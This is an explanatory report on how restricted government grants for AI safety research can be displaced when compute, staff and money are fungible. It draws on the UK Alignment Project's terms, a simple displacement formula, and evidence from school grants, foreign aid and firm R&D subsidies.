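# Enforcing Use Restrictions on Government Grants for AI Safety Research When Compute and Staff Are Fungible

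## What a use restriction on a safety grant is, and the two ways it can fail

A government grant is money that a public body gives an organisation for a stated purpose, on written terms, without buying the result. Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia now give grants for AI safety research, which is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. The terms of these grants normally include a use restriction, which limits what the recipient may do with the money, or with the computing time or staff it pays for.

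A laboratory can comply with a use restriction without doing any more safety research. Suppose it was going to spend £1 million of its own money on safety research this year, and a ministry gives it another £1 million for the same purpose. The laboratory can spend the whole grant on safety research, pass its audit, and move its own £1 million to building a more powerful model. The accounts would show the grant paying for safety research, but its effect would be to fund the more powerful model.

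### Grants, contracts, tax credits and compute

In August 2025, an applicant asked the AI Security Institute (AISI), the part of the British government that assesses the risks of advanced AI, whether its research funding was a gift or a contract. AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that the funding is typically neither, and that a grant comes with a funding agreement that sets out milestones, monitoring and a payment schedule.

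A grant funds the researchers' own project, whereas under a procurement contract the state orders something and takes delivery of it. In the AISI programme, grant recipients also keep the intellectual property, and the government gets a free licence to use it. American federal grant agreements are still legally binding contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conditioning Federal Grant Awards* (2025), and British recipients confirm in writing that they intend to be legally bound.

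With a tax credit, a company spends its own money on research that fits a definition in the tax code and pays less tax as a result. No official chooses the project or signs an agreement about it, so there is no project-specific promise to enforce. In-kind compute is computing time that the funder gives in place of money, for instance as credit with a cloud provider. It can come under a grant agreement with the same sort of restriction.

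Possible recipients differ in their resources and in what else they do. A university group may have salaried researchers and very little hardware. A non-profit institute may do only safety research. A frontier company, one of the few developers that train the most capable models, has large amounts of compute and staff. It uses most of them for other things, including capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able and includes training stronger models. The worry that resources will be moved is greatest for the frontier company, because it has the most to move and capability research is an attractive use for them.

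### The Alignment Project and its terms

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a substantial current example of public support, opened in July 2025 with about £15 million. By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Private donors therefore account for at least a fifth of the money. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and 60 successful projects. Individual grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get cloud computing and API credits (prepaid access to models hosted by another company). The department promised a second round for summer 2026, but the institute's page for *The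 Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

The recipients AISI showcases are LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and academics at Yale, MIT and Stanford. Frontier companies take part mostly as donors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. For-profit applicants could apply, but AISI told them to expect venture capital instead of a grant. British subsidy law may also exclude an organisation that sells goods or services if it has already received more than £315,000 in a certain class of small subsidies over three fiscal years. The programme therefore gives most of its grants to organisations for which the problem is milder than for a frontier company.

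Canadian support runs through the same fund. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, are both members of the coalition, and the AI Security Institute warned applicants in *How to apply* that other funders' terms may differ from the British ones. An American agency awarding a federal grant would follow government-wide guidance and add its own conditions. The Congressional Research Service notes that if the agency considers a recipient high-risk, it can reimburse costs instead of advancing money, and monitor the recipient more closely. The agency can terminate the award if the recipient breaks the terms.

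The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes a standard grant agreement with strict controls on the grant money. The recipient must use the grant "solely for the delivery of the Funded Activities" and may not alter those activities. It spends first, then submits monthly claims with evidence. Each year an independent auditor must confirm how the grant was spent, either through accounts that separate it from other funds or through a certificate. DSIT and the National Audit Office can also send in their own auditors for up to seven years after the agreement ends. If the recipient uses the grant for anything else, DSIT can suspend payment, reduce or terminate the grant, or demand some or all of the money back within 30 days, but it must first give the recipient a chance to remedy any breach that can be remedied.

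The rules on individual costs are just as concrete, but they allow some flexibility. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows salaries only for time that staff spend directly on the project and can support with "a full audit trail". Cloud access must be essential to the research. Equipment, however, qualifies if more than half of its use is for the project, and recipients can claim overheads at a flat 20% of labour costs without further paperwork.

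Other British funders use similar tools. Under its terms for grants to individuals, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a member of the same coalition, pays only for eligible project spending, forbids duplicate funding and reclaims unspent money (ARIA, 2024). The grant terms on the documentation site for Isambard, a supercomputer service in Bristol, require recipients to declare any other public funding for the same costs. Isambard's *Schedule 1* also makes them accountable for managing the grant's finances.

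All of these terms apply to the funder's money, and very little in them covers the recipient's own spending. DSIT defines duplicate funding as undeclared money for the same purpose from a third party, meaning anyone other than the department and the recipient, so the rule doesn't cover the recipient's own budget. The agreement also doesn't require the recipient to keep spending what it spent on safety before.

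Two clauses come close to barring a recipient from using the grant to free its own money for other work. One requires the recipient to prevent any "cross-subsidy" of its other economic or research activities. A determined lawyer might argue that a grant subsidises a commercial model if it frees the recipient's own money for that model. But the clause is in the part of the letter about subsidy law, where the usual concern is whether public money has paid for a commercial activity. The agreement also gives no figure for the recipient's prior spending, so there is no baseline for measuring a shift. The other clause excludes activities that other sources already fund in full. A recipient can avoid it by not committing its own money until it hears whether it has won the grant.

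AISI came closest to testing what applicants would have done without the money when it asked them, at the application stage, to justify why they would "need financial assistance" to do the research. But none of the five selection criteria (relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity) covers this, and the programme pays 100% of eligible costs, so a successful applicant need not contribute anything of its own.

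Nvidia's recent pledge looks similar, but it is a private donation. On 14 October 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*, the chipmaker promised Britain computing resources worth $50 million a year for five years. One year of that exceeds the whole first round of the Alignment Project at any recent exchange rate. The only restriction so far is a sentence in a press release that describes the compute as "dedicated to agentic safety and security research" (agentic systems carry out tasks on their own). The company has still to agree on providers and commercial terms. One of the laboratories it names, University College London's SOFAIR, works on new open-source AI architectures. Some people would call this capability research and others would not, which is an early sign of how hard safety research is to define. Until there are terms, outsiders can't tell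 what would count as misuse or who could object to it.

### Why the resources are interchangeable

Resources are fungible when one unit can replace another. Money is the clearest example, because a pound from the ministry buys the same things as a pound from customers, even if the recipient keeps them in separate bank accounts.

Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one hour on one of the processors that train and run AI models. GPU-hours are almost perfectly fungible within a single cluster but less so across clusters. A company cannot easily add credits at a cloud provider to a large training run on its own machines, and API credits mostly buy answers from an existing model. Granting compute instead of money is therefore probably safer against outright misuse, but it does much less to restrict how the recipient uses its own hardware. The company can move its safety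 experiments to the donated cloud and use the hours this frees on its own machines for the training run. A developer that treats its compute as one pool, as Anthropic describes its own, can do this just by reordering its job queue.

Staff are the least fungible of the three, at least in the short run. A specialist in reading the internal workings of models may be of limited use on a training team, and may refuse to join one. Staff become more fungible over a year or two, because a manager can use the grant to pay the safety researcher's salary and open the next vacancy in capability research, without anyone having to change jobs.

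The Alignment Project's timetable makes this a practical matter. AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funds directly, expected work to start about two weeks after signature, and excluded training costs because teams should already have the skills. Much of such a grant will therefore tend to go to people already on a payroll. That need not mean the grant replaces other funding. AISI allows time for recruitment where a project needs it, and many university researchers hold fixed-term posts that end when the funding does, so the grant may be what keeps them in the field. But a payslip naming the project looks the same whether or not the grant replaced other funding.

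### Diversion and displacement

A recipient can defeat the purpose of a use restriction in two ways. In diversion, the recipient uses the funded resource for work the grant does not permit. For example, a laboratory receives computing time to test whether models deceive their users, and its engineers use some of it to train a coding model. In displacement, the recipient uses the funded resource for the permitted work but moves its own resources from that work to something else. The laboratory runs all its deception tests on the granted time, cancels the tests it had planned to run on its own machines, and trains the coding model there.

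Suppose a laboratory owns 50,000 GPU-hours and, without a grant, would devote 10,000 to safety research and 40,000 to capability research. A government then gives it another 10,000 hours for safety research only.

| | Granted hours on safety | Own hours on safety | All hours on safety | All hours on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Grant adds in full | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
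| Diversion of 4,000 hours | 6,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 44,000 |
| Full displacement | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The laboratory that diverts 4,000 hours has broken its agreement and may have to repay the money, but it has still done 6,000 more hours of safety research than it would have done without the grant. The laboratory that displaces has kept to its agreement but done no extra safety research, and its capability research has grown by the full amount of the grant. An auditor who checks only the first column will report the diversion and miss the displacement, which is more harmful.

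Displacement can also happen without bad faith. A competent research director who learns that a grant will cover the deception tests would move the money she had budgeted for them to other work. She may not think the decision has anything to do with the grant's terms, and under an agreement like DSIT's she would probably be right. Diversion is harder to commit innocently, although loose records or shared equipment can lead to it.

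### Binding in law and binding in effect

People who argue over whether such a restriction "binds" often mean different things by the word. A restriction binds in law if the funder or a court can impose consequences for a breach, such as repayment. It binds in effect if it changes what research the recipient does.

A condition can bind in law without changing the research, as in the displacement row of the table, where the laboratory obeys the condition but does the research it would have done anyway. A condition can also influence research even if nobody could ever sue to enforce it. With a donation like Nvidia's, a doctoral student who would have liked to use the free compute for something else may stick to safety work because she hopes for another allocation next year.

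A non-profit that does only safety research would spend an unrestricted gift exactly as it spends a restricted grant. The restriction has no effect on it, but the grant may still pay for research that would not otherwise exist. To judge the grant, an official has to compare the recipient's safety research with what it would have done without the grant. To judge the restriction, she has to compare that research with what the recipient would have done with the same money unrestricted. She can't make either comparison from the reports and audits that DSIT requires alone, because they cover the funded project, so a clean audit doesn't show that the money did any good.

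## Estimating how much extra safety research a restricted grant buys

Economists who study foreign aid have tried for decades to work out what recipients would have done without the money, because a government that receives money for schools can cut its own schools budget and spend the savings on weapons. Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop (1999) reasoned in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* that if a donor pays for a project the recipient would have undertaken anyway, the aid finances some other expenditure. According to the World Bank's *How do we know we get what we pay for?*, the donor has really funded the project that the recipient would not otherwise have undertaken.

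### The fungibility objection

The fungibility objection is that a grant restricted to AI safety research mostly pays for whatever the recipient would do with extra money. It depends on four premises, none of which holds for every recipient: the recipient already pays for safety research, it can move those resources to other work, it wants to move them, and the funder can't see what it would have done without the grant.

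Frontier companies already pay for safety research. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked at staffing and likened the investment in safety roles to a rounding error. But 6% of a very large budget can exceed any grant a ministry is likely to give, so the whole grant could displace safety spending the company would have made anyway. This objection doesn't apply to a university group that could not start its project without the grant, because it has no such spending to displace.

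Companies can also move people faster than one might expect. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that it is now moving more than 100 others. These people moved towards safety, the opposite of what one would expect from the objection. Still, if engineers can switch from training models to safeguards at short notice, some can presumably switch back.

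It is harder to tell whether a company wants to move resources away from safety. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, which a company trying to minimise safety spending would be unlikely to do. But displacement doesn't require bad faith. Most organisations probably already spend about as much on each activity as they think worthwhile, and a company that does this with safety would rather put most of any extra money into something else.

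The best-supported premise is that the funder doesn't know the baseline, which is what the company would have spent on safety without the grant. Aid donors often estimate what a government would have spent from its past budgets. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu explain in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* that this works badly because the government's own resources swing from year to year, several donors may be paying at once, and some aid never passes through the budget. The year-to-year swings are extreme at a fast-growing AI company, where last year's safety spending may be far below what the company had already planned for this year.

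Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that outsiders can't see inside AI labs and proposes publishing how the company allocates compute, which would help a funder a good deal. But the 6% figure is the company's own estimate for about one week, and even a perfect record wouldn't show how much safety research a company would have done without the grant. Counting publications is a weaker substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which tries to measure the safety share of companies' research, warns that the link between what it measures and the quantity of interest is dubious.

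### Deriving the estimate

Feyzioglu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a government that buys only defence and education. Aid for education lets it buy more of both, but it must spend at least the amount of the aid on education. If the government can freely move its own money, it will choose the same mix as it would with unrestricted cash, unless that mix would put less than the amount of the aid into education.

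The same reasoning gives an estimate for a safety grant. Three quantities matter:

- G is the size of the grant.
- S is what the recipient would spend on safety research from its own money without the grant.
- m is the share of any free extra money that it would put into safety research.

If the grant came with no restriction, the recipient would raise its safety spending by mG, to a total of S + mG. A restriction that only traces the grant requires safety spending of at least G, because the recipient can satisfy it by spending the whole grant on safety and none of its own money. Total safety spending is therefore whichever is larger, S + mG or G. Subtracting the S that the recipient would have spent anyway gives:

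**additional safety research = max(mG, G − S)**

The restriction changes the recipient's spending only when the grant G exceeds S/(1 − m). A smaller grant has the same effect as an unrestricted grant of the same size. Above that threshold, the recipient has already moved all of its own safety money to other uses, so each further dollar of the grant adds a dollar of safety research.

Two hypothetical recipients show how much the estimate can vary. One is a large developer (the company), and the other is a small non-profit that does mostly safety research (the institute).

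| | Company | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Own spending on safety (S) | $200m | $2m |
| Own spending on other work | $1.8bn (capability research) | $1m |
| Share of extra money for safety (m) | 10% | two thirds |
| Grant (G) | $50m | $10m |
| mG | $5m | $6.7m |
| G − S | −$150m | $8m |
| **Additional safety research** | **$5m** | **$8m** |
| Own money freed for other work | $45m | $2m |
| Grant size at which the restriction starts to matter | $222m | $6m |

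The company spends the $50m grant on safety as promised, but cuts its own safety budget from $200m to $155m. Its total safety spending rises by $5m, to $205m, and its capability research grows by $45m. The restriction has no effect, since an unrestricted $50m would have led to the same totals. The institute spends its whole $10m grant on safety and moves the $2m it used to spend on safety to other work. Its safety spending therefore rises by $8m, compared with the company's $5m. An unrestricted grant would have raised it by $6.7m, so the restriction accounts for about $1.3m of the increase.

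Of the three quantities, m is the hardest to estimate. Both examples set it equal to the share of its budget that the recipient already spends on safety, which is convenient but may be wrong. A company that has just decided to expand its safety team may put far more than its usual share of new money into safety, while a company whose safety team already has everything it asked for may put in nothing. Anthropic's 6% is an average share of compute, not the share of the next dollar that the company would spend on safety, so an official who used it as m to predict $3m of extra research from a $50m grant could be wrong.

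A grant may change almost nothing about what a very rich company does. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and $50m is less than a tenth of one per cent of that. A company with that much money doesn't wait for a ministry's grant before it starts a project. It could leave the money that the grant frees in the bank or pay it to shareholders, in which case the grant would speed up neither safety nor capability research. That would waste public money but do less harm than the table suggests.

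### What makes resources harder to move

The estimate above assumes that the recipient can move its own resources freely. Feyzioglu and colleagues also cover the case in which it can treat only a fraction φ of the aid as free money. As long as the recipient has enough safety spending of its own to cut, the additional research is then (1 − φ)G + φmG. If the invented company can treat only 60% of its $50m grant as free money, it does $23m of extra safety research instead of $5m. Modest obstacles to moving resources can therefore change the estimate more than anything the official could plausibly learn about m.

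Specialist staff lower φ because they can't easily switch to training models. Separate computing clusters also lower it because a company can't easily combine their hours in one training run. But the formula counts dollars, so it can overstate how much research a grant adds when specialists are scarce. If there are very few interpretability researchers (who study the internal workings of models) to hire, a grant may mostly raise their salaries.

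A company can also take time to turn money into compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. So there is compute for them to buy, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used new revenue and investment to expand their compute faster than the world total has grown. But a company that has to wait a year for new capacity can't do much with freed money in the meantime. This is a reason to be careful with grants of compute. When a company is shorter of compute than cash, donated compute can free its own compute for capability research, and could speed up that research more than a cheque of the same value.

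The company may use the freed compute to serve customers rather than for capability research. Serving customers doesn't make any model stronger, although the revenue can pay for research later. If the compute stays in research, it will more likely go to experiments than to the final training of a new model. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The $45m in the table is therefore best read as an upper limit on the extra capability research.

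### Which developers to subsidise

A grant to one developer may also change what its rivals do, which the formula ignores. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this. Developers race to build a new technology, and each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

- performance: p = B · X_p^β
- safety: s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute that a developer spends on performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how quickly results grow as compute increases. The important parameter is θ. When it is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe.

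A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, and its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone suffers a loss. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the point at which no developer could do better by changing its plans. They checked their claims over many combinations of parameters but did not prove them mathematically.

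They found that a large enough discount on one developer's compute makes disaster as unlikely as one likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful. Unless θ is low, though, increasing the discount from zero lowers safety at first, because the favoured developer puts more into performance and safety doesn't keep up. In one set of runs, where the favoured developer paid half price and one developer was twice as productive as the other, giving no subsidy was safest when θ was high.

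Giving the discount to the more safety-conscious developer doesn't reliably fix this. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is expensive to achieve. If its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, the official should favour the cautious developer, at least when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the developer is only somewhat more cautious than its rival, subsidising it often lowers safety. They also tried defining caution by how bad a developer thinks a disaster would be. Under many parameter values, subsidising the less cautious developer was then better, because a subsidy to the cautious one led its rival to sacrifice safety to keep up, and the cautious developer couldn't always make up for that.

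These results don't apply directly to a fixed grant. The model's subsidy lowers the price of every unit of compute, whether the developer uses it for safety or performance. The developers have no fixed budget and buy compute as long as it is worth the price. If one of them received a fixed sum smaller than its existing safety spending, it would keep the money and change nothing, as if m were zero. The warning applies better to a standing discount, such as cheap access to a public supercomputer, or to a company that is short of cash. The model also assumes that developers value safety only because they would lose the prize and more in a disaster, so it is little help to an official assessing a non-profit that isn't racing anyone.

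An official who still wants to favour cautious developers needs some way to recognise them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall safety grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so the ranking could change considerably during a grant of several years. In the model, a subsidy also helps only if the gap between two companies is large enough, and a ranking doesn't show whether it is.

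### Choosing work that companies neglect

A funder may find it easier to choose the right project than the right company. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its products more useful. Work on human feedback in training, which made up 39% of the papers, makes chatbots much more helpful, so a company has good commercial reasons to pay for it without a grant.

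Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three areas. The first was "model organisms", simple models deliberately built with dangerous traits, such as deception, so that researchers can study them. This area had one paper, and companies may fear that such work will alarm the public or encourage regulation. The second was multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from AI systems interacting with each other. It had no papers, partly because it is hard to blame any one company for such harm. The third was safety by design, the search for kinds of AI that are safer from the start. It had two papers and would take years to produce benefits.

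Restricting a grant to one of these areas changes the formula in the funder's favour, because S then includes only the recipient's spending on that area. Suppose the invented company spends $1m of its $200m safety budget on multi-agent safety. A $50m grant for multi-agent safety alone then adds at least $49m to that area. The effect on total safety research depends on how the company views the new work. If it regards all safety research as interchangeable, it can cut its other safety projects by $44m, leaving the same $5m total increase as before. If it would never have paid for multi-agent safety research itself, it has little reason to cut anything else, and nearly the whole grant is additional. The company's weak incentive to do the work therefore matters, as well as how little of it the company currently does.

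The data are more than two years old, so an official would have to redo the count before relying on it. The count also omits unpublished research and some published work by DeepMind on how AI agents cooperate. A company may also take up neglected work later. The count included no papers on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers, but Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more of this research if outsiders showed that it was promising. Work that companies neglect may also already have another backer. For example, ARIA was putting £59m into one approach to safety by design.

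It can be worth funding work that companies would do anyway. Companies have strong incentives to develop safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous properties, but they also have an incentive to make the tests easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought it might be valuable for governments and philanthropists to support evaluations regardless of how much companies spend on them. Counting only the additional dollars spent on safety research would leave out the value of making evaluations more independent.

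### When displaced money is still well spent

Some people answer the fungibility objection by arguing that displacement does little harm if the recipient is trustworthy. *Should we worry about fungibility of health aid?* argues that when donors rush into health and lose interest in infrastructure, the most sensible thing a government can do is shift its own budget from health to infrastructure. Similarly, if every ministry wants to fund interpretability, a research director could use her own money for security or monitoring, and she may know better than the ministries what her laboratory needs.

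A frontier company's reply depends on the claim that capability research can itself serve safety. *The Checklist*, an essay written from a frontier developer's point of view, argues that the developer's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and that it would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it botched a training run. If that is right, some of the freed $45m eventually helps safety. But a company could defend almost any capability spending this way, and the argument doesn't account for rivals that may cut corners to keep up.

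*Fungibility and sloppy thinking* distinguishes a donor's duty to make sure the recipient uses aid for its stated purpose from the duty to make sure the aid is good value once its indirect effects are counted. An official can put rough numbers on those effects. The company's grant adds $5m of safety research and at most $45m of capability research. If all $45m goes to capability research, the grant makes AI safer only if a dollar of safety research does more than nine times as much good as a dollar of capability research does harm. People will disagree about whether it does, because some think this company's capability research is dangerous and others think it is harmless or even helpful. The institute's grant adds $8m of safety research and frees $2m for other work, so it would pass the same test even if a dollar of that other work did almost four times as much harm as a dollar of safety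 research does good.

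## What studies of earlier grants found about displacement

The estimate that a $50m grant buys only $5m of extra safety research assumes that the company treats the grant like any other income. Economists have tested that assumption on American school districts, governments that receive foreign aid and firms that receive research subsidies. Their estimates range from no displacement to complete displacement. None of these studies covered AI safety grants, so applying their results to an AI laboratory requires inference.

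### Grants to states and school districts

In standard theory, a federal grant to an American state acts like a small rise in its residents' incomes. People spend most of their extra income on themselves, so the state should raise public spending by only 5 to 10 cents per dollar of grant and return the rest through lower taxes. Hines and Thaler (1995), in *The Flypaper Effect*, compared this prediction with the evidence and reported that many researchers had found far larger increases in spending, in some cases nearly the whole grant. Economists call this the flypaper effect because the money seems to stick where it lands.

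The theory concerned unconditional grants, so the money apparently stayed where it was given even without a use restriction. Hines and Thaler also reviewed studies that found similar behaviour in firms. If AI companies behaved this way, a research director who received £1 million for interpretability would add it to her interpretability budget, and the fungibility objection would be much weaker.

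Part of the effect may be a statistical mistake, though. A later National Bureau of Economic Research paper, also called *The Flypaper Effect*, lists several possible explanations. Researchers may have counted matching grants as lump sums, although a matching grant rewards the recipient for spending more. They may also have left out a factor that raises both grants and spending. For example, a state that wants roads may lobby harder for road money, and would have built many of the roads anyway. But the effect could also be real, if voters don't notice the grant and so don't ask for a tax cut.

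The best-known test for displacement in a restricted grant concerns Title I, the largest federal programme for American schools. It pays school districts according to how many poor children they have, and they must spend the money on extra teaching for pupils who are behind. Poor districts get larger grants but also raise less money of their own, so simply comparing districts with large and small grants would be misleading. Gordon (2003), in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending*, avoided this problem by using a change in the government's counts of poor children. The counts came from the census, which happens every ten years, and in 1993 the government replaced the 1980 figures with those from 1990. Some districts' grants jumped and others fell, even though actual poverty had changed little since the year before. Gordon calculated how much of each change came from the new counts alone,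 and followed about 7,000 districts for up to three years.

For each extra dollar of Title I money, she estimated these changes per pupil:

| Years after the new counts | Total school revenue | Local revenue | Spending on teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +$0.98 | −$0.20 | +$1.40 |
| Two | +$0.54 | −$0.95 | +$0.96 |
| Three | −$0.04 | −$1.21 | +$0.12 |

In the first year, school spending rose by almost the full amount of the grant. By the third year, local governments had cut their own contributions by more than the grant, and the schools had about as much money as they would have had without it. The districts had generally followed the programme's rules. Data from the first year alone would have shown a clear flypaper effect.

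Gordon warns against relying on the exact figures because the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for the third-year effect on total revenue runs from a loss of 96 cents to a gain of 88 cents. The cut in local revenue is better established, with an interval from about 55 cents to $1.88. One of her checks also found that in the year before the change, local revenue was already rising faster in the districts that were about to gain. Gordon points out that this is the opposite of what happened later, so an existing trend can't explain the fall. But some of the fall may have been revenue returning to normal after an unusually good year.

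Other studies of Title I found less displacement. Gordon cites a 1978 analysis by the economist Martin Feldstein in which each extra grant dollar raised total spending by about 80 cents. Cascio, Gordon and Reber (2013), in *Local Responses to Federal Grants*, studied the programme's introduction in the American South in the 1960s and found that school spending rose by 50 cents per grant dollar. The programme was new and the South was the country's poorest region, so this result may not be a good guide to the effect of a top-up to an established programme.

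The most recent estimate, in Lee's *Supplanting or Supplementing* (2026), covers 2008 to 2017. A district qualifies for one part of Title I if at least 15% of its school-age children are poor. Lee compared districts just above and just below this line, which should be alike in most other ways. Districts above it showed no systematic fall in revenue for day-to-day operations, but they spent 6–7% less on capital projects, mainly because they built less, and took on less long-term debt. These results may not hold for districts much richer or poorer than those near the line.

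A funder that checked only the operating budgets of Lee's districts would have concluded that the grant displaced nothing. A funder would make the same mistake with a laboratory if it checked the safety team's salaries but ignored the team's share of next year's hardware.

### Foreign aid

Aid donors face much the same problem with a ministry of finance. Feyzioglu and colleagues studied annual data from 1971 to 1990. In 14 developing countries, government spending rose by 95 cents for each extra dollar of aid. In a group of 38 countries, it rose by only 33 cents, and they attribute the remainder to tax relief. They chose both groups largely by which countries had enough data, so neither is a representative sample. The large gap between the two figures is a reason not to quote either alone.

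These totals show whether governments spent the aid at all. To see whether it reached the intended sector, Feyzioglu and colleagues looked at cheap loans for particular purposes in the 14 countries. They estimated φ, the fraction of the money that a government can treat as its own:

- For agriculture, φ was about 1.
- For energy, it was 0.65 in their simpler estimates and 0.92 when they estimated all the sectors together.
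- For transport and communication, it was close to zero, so the loans added about a dollar of spending per dollar lent.
- For education, the simpler estimates were inconclusive, but estimating the sectors together with data on public investment led them to conclude that governments had moved their own money elsewhere.
- For health, the data were too weak to tell.

Feyzioglu and colleagues weren't sure why transport was different, but they suggested two reasons. Many transport loans required the government to pay a share of the project. Transport projects also tend to be large and indivisible, so a government has little room to cut its own share. An AI safety grant could copy the first feature more easily than the second, since most safety research consists of small projects that a laboratory can shrink or drop one at a time. The sector estimates cover only loans, because the researchers couldn't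 find data on grants by sector. If countries that received more loans for a sector also received more grants for it, the estimates would understate displacement.

The economist Nicolas van de Sijpe has argued that studies of this kind can also overstate displacement, because they count what he calls off-budget aid. This aid never enters the recipient government's accounts, for instance when a donor hires a consultant directly. Suppose a donor spends $10m on health in a country, giving $4m to the health ministry and paying $6m straight to foreign doctors. If the government doesn't cut its own health spending, its recorded health spending rises by $4m. A researcher who compares that $4m with the donor's $10m will conclude that the government displaced 60% of the aid, when it displaced none.

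His remedy is to judge the two kinds of aid against different benchmarks, as he explains in *Fungibility and off-budget aid*, a post for CSAE, a development economics centre at Oxford. If there is no displacement, a dollar of on-budget aid should raise the government's recorded spending by a dollar, while a dollar of off-budget aid should leave it unchanged. If displacement is complete, on-budget aid should leave recorded spending unchanged and a dollar of off-budget aid should lower it by a dollar.

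He applied this to education and health aid, using technical cooperation (mostly training and expert advice) as a proxy for off-budget aid. Governments cut their own spending very little in response. Aid for sector programmes, which does pass through the budget, also seemed to add about a dollar of spending per dollar of aid, but that estimate became unstable when he let spending depend on the previous year's. Because there was very little sector programme aid to measure and technical cooperation is only a proxy, his result is stronger as a criticism of earlier work than as proof that aid is never fungible.

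Donated compute is off-budget in this sense. If a ministry pays a cloud provider directly and there is no displacement, the laboratory's own safety spending should stay the same. An official who expected that spending to rise by the value of the credits would wrongly suspect displacement. An official who counted the credits as part of the laboratory's own spending could miss real displacement.

Displacement can also mislead evaluators about whether the funded work was any good. AidData's *How does foreign aid change public spending in a country* warns that many evaluations may severely understate what aid achieves because they ignore the other spending it displaces. Gordon makes a similar point about Title I, where evaluators had often found that pupils didn't catch up. A classroom aide should help children equally whoever pays her salary, so these results may only show that the schools had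 few extra aides. If a laboratory published no more safety research after a grant than before, an evaluator couldn't tell from this whether the funded project had failed or had replaced another good one.

### Research subsidies to firms

Studies of research subsidies to companies are closer to the case of an AI developer, because companies don't have voters who want a tax cut, but the results still disagree. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, studied the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which American federal agencies fund research at small companies. Firms that already do more research win more awards, so a simple comparison makes the programme look better than it is. To correct for this, Wallsten used the amount of money the agencies had available for each firm's kind of research, which affects a firm's chance of an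 award but not how good the firm is. He estimated that firms cut their own research spending by about a dollar for every dollar they won. His sample was small and was weighted towards publicly traded firms, which are easier to study because they publish accounts but probably also find it easier to raise money elsewhere.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same programme, using awards from the Department of Energy. Officials there rank the applicants in each competition, so Howell could compare firms that just won with firms that just missed out. An early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patents and revenue. The effects were stronger for firms that were short of money. Howell argues that the award paid for a prototype, which showed investors that the technology worked.

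The two studies contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because Howell measured what happened to the firms, not how much of their own money they put into research. Still, if her winners had merely replaced their own money with the government's, it is hard to see why they did so much better than the firms that narrowly lost.

*The Effectiveness of R&D Subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) combined the results of 52 studies and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish striking findings. It rejected the claim that subsidies crowd out private research spending, but found no sign that they stimulate much extra private spending. On average, firms seem to keep their own research budgets about the same and add the subsidy. This average can hide large differences between programmes and between kinds of firm, and few of the firms can have had nearly as much cash as a frontier AI company.

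All of this work depends on firms reporting their research spending honestly. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) studies a case in which many did not. China taxed corporate income at 15% instead of the usual 25% for firms that spent more than a set share of their sales on research. The share was 3%, 4% or 6%, depending on the firm's size. A firm just below the threshold could therefore save a lot of tax by reporting slightly more research spending.

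Chen and colleagues found that implausibly many firms reported research spending just above the threshold. Other administrative costs dropped sharply at the same point, which suggests that firms had relabelled ordinary office expenses as research. They estimated that this relabelling made up about 24% of reported research spending, but they couldn't observe it directly, so the figure depends on their model of how firms behave. Much of the increase in research was real, and they estimated that it made firms more productive.

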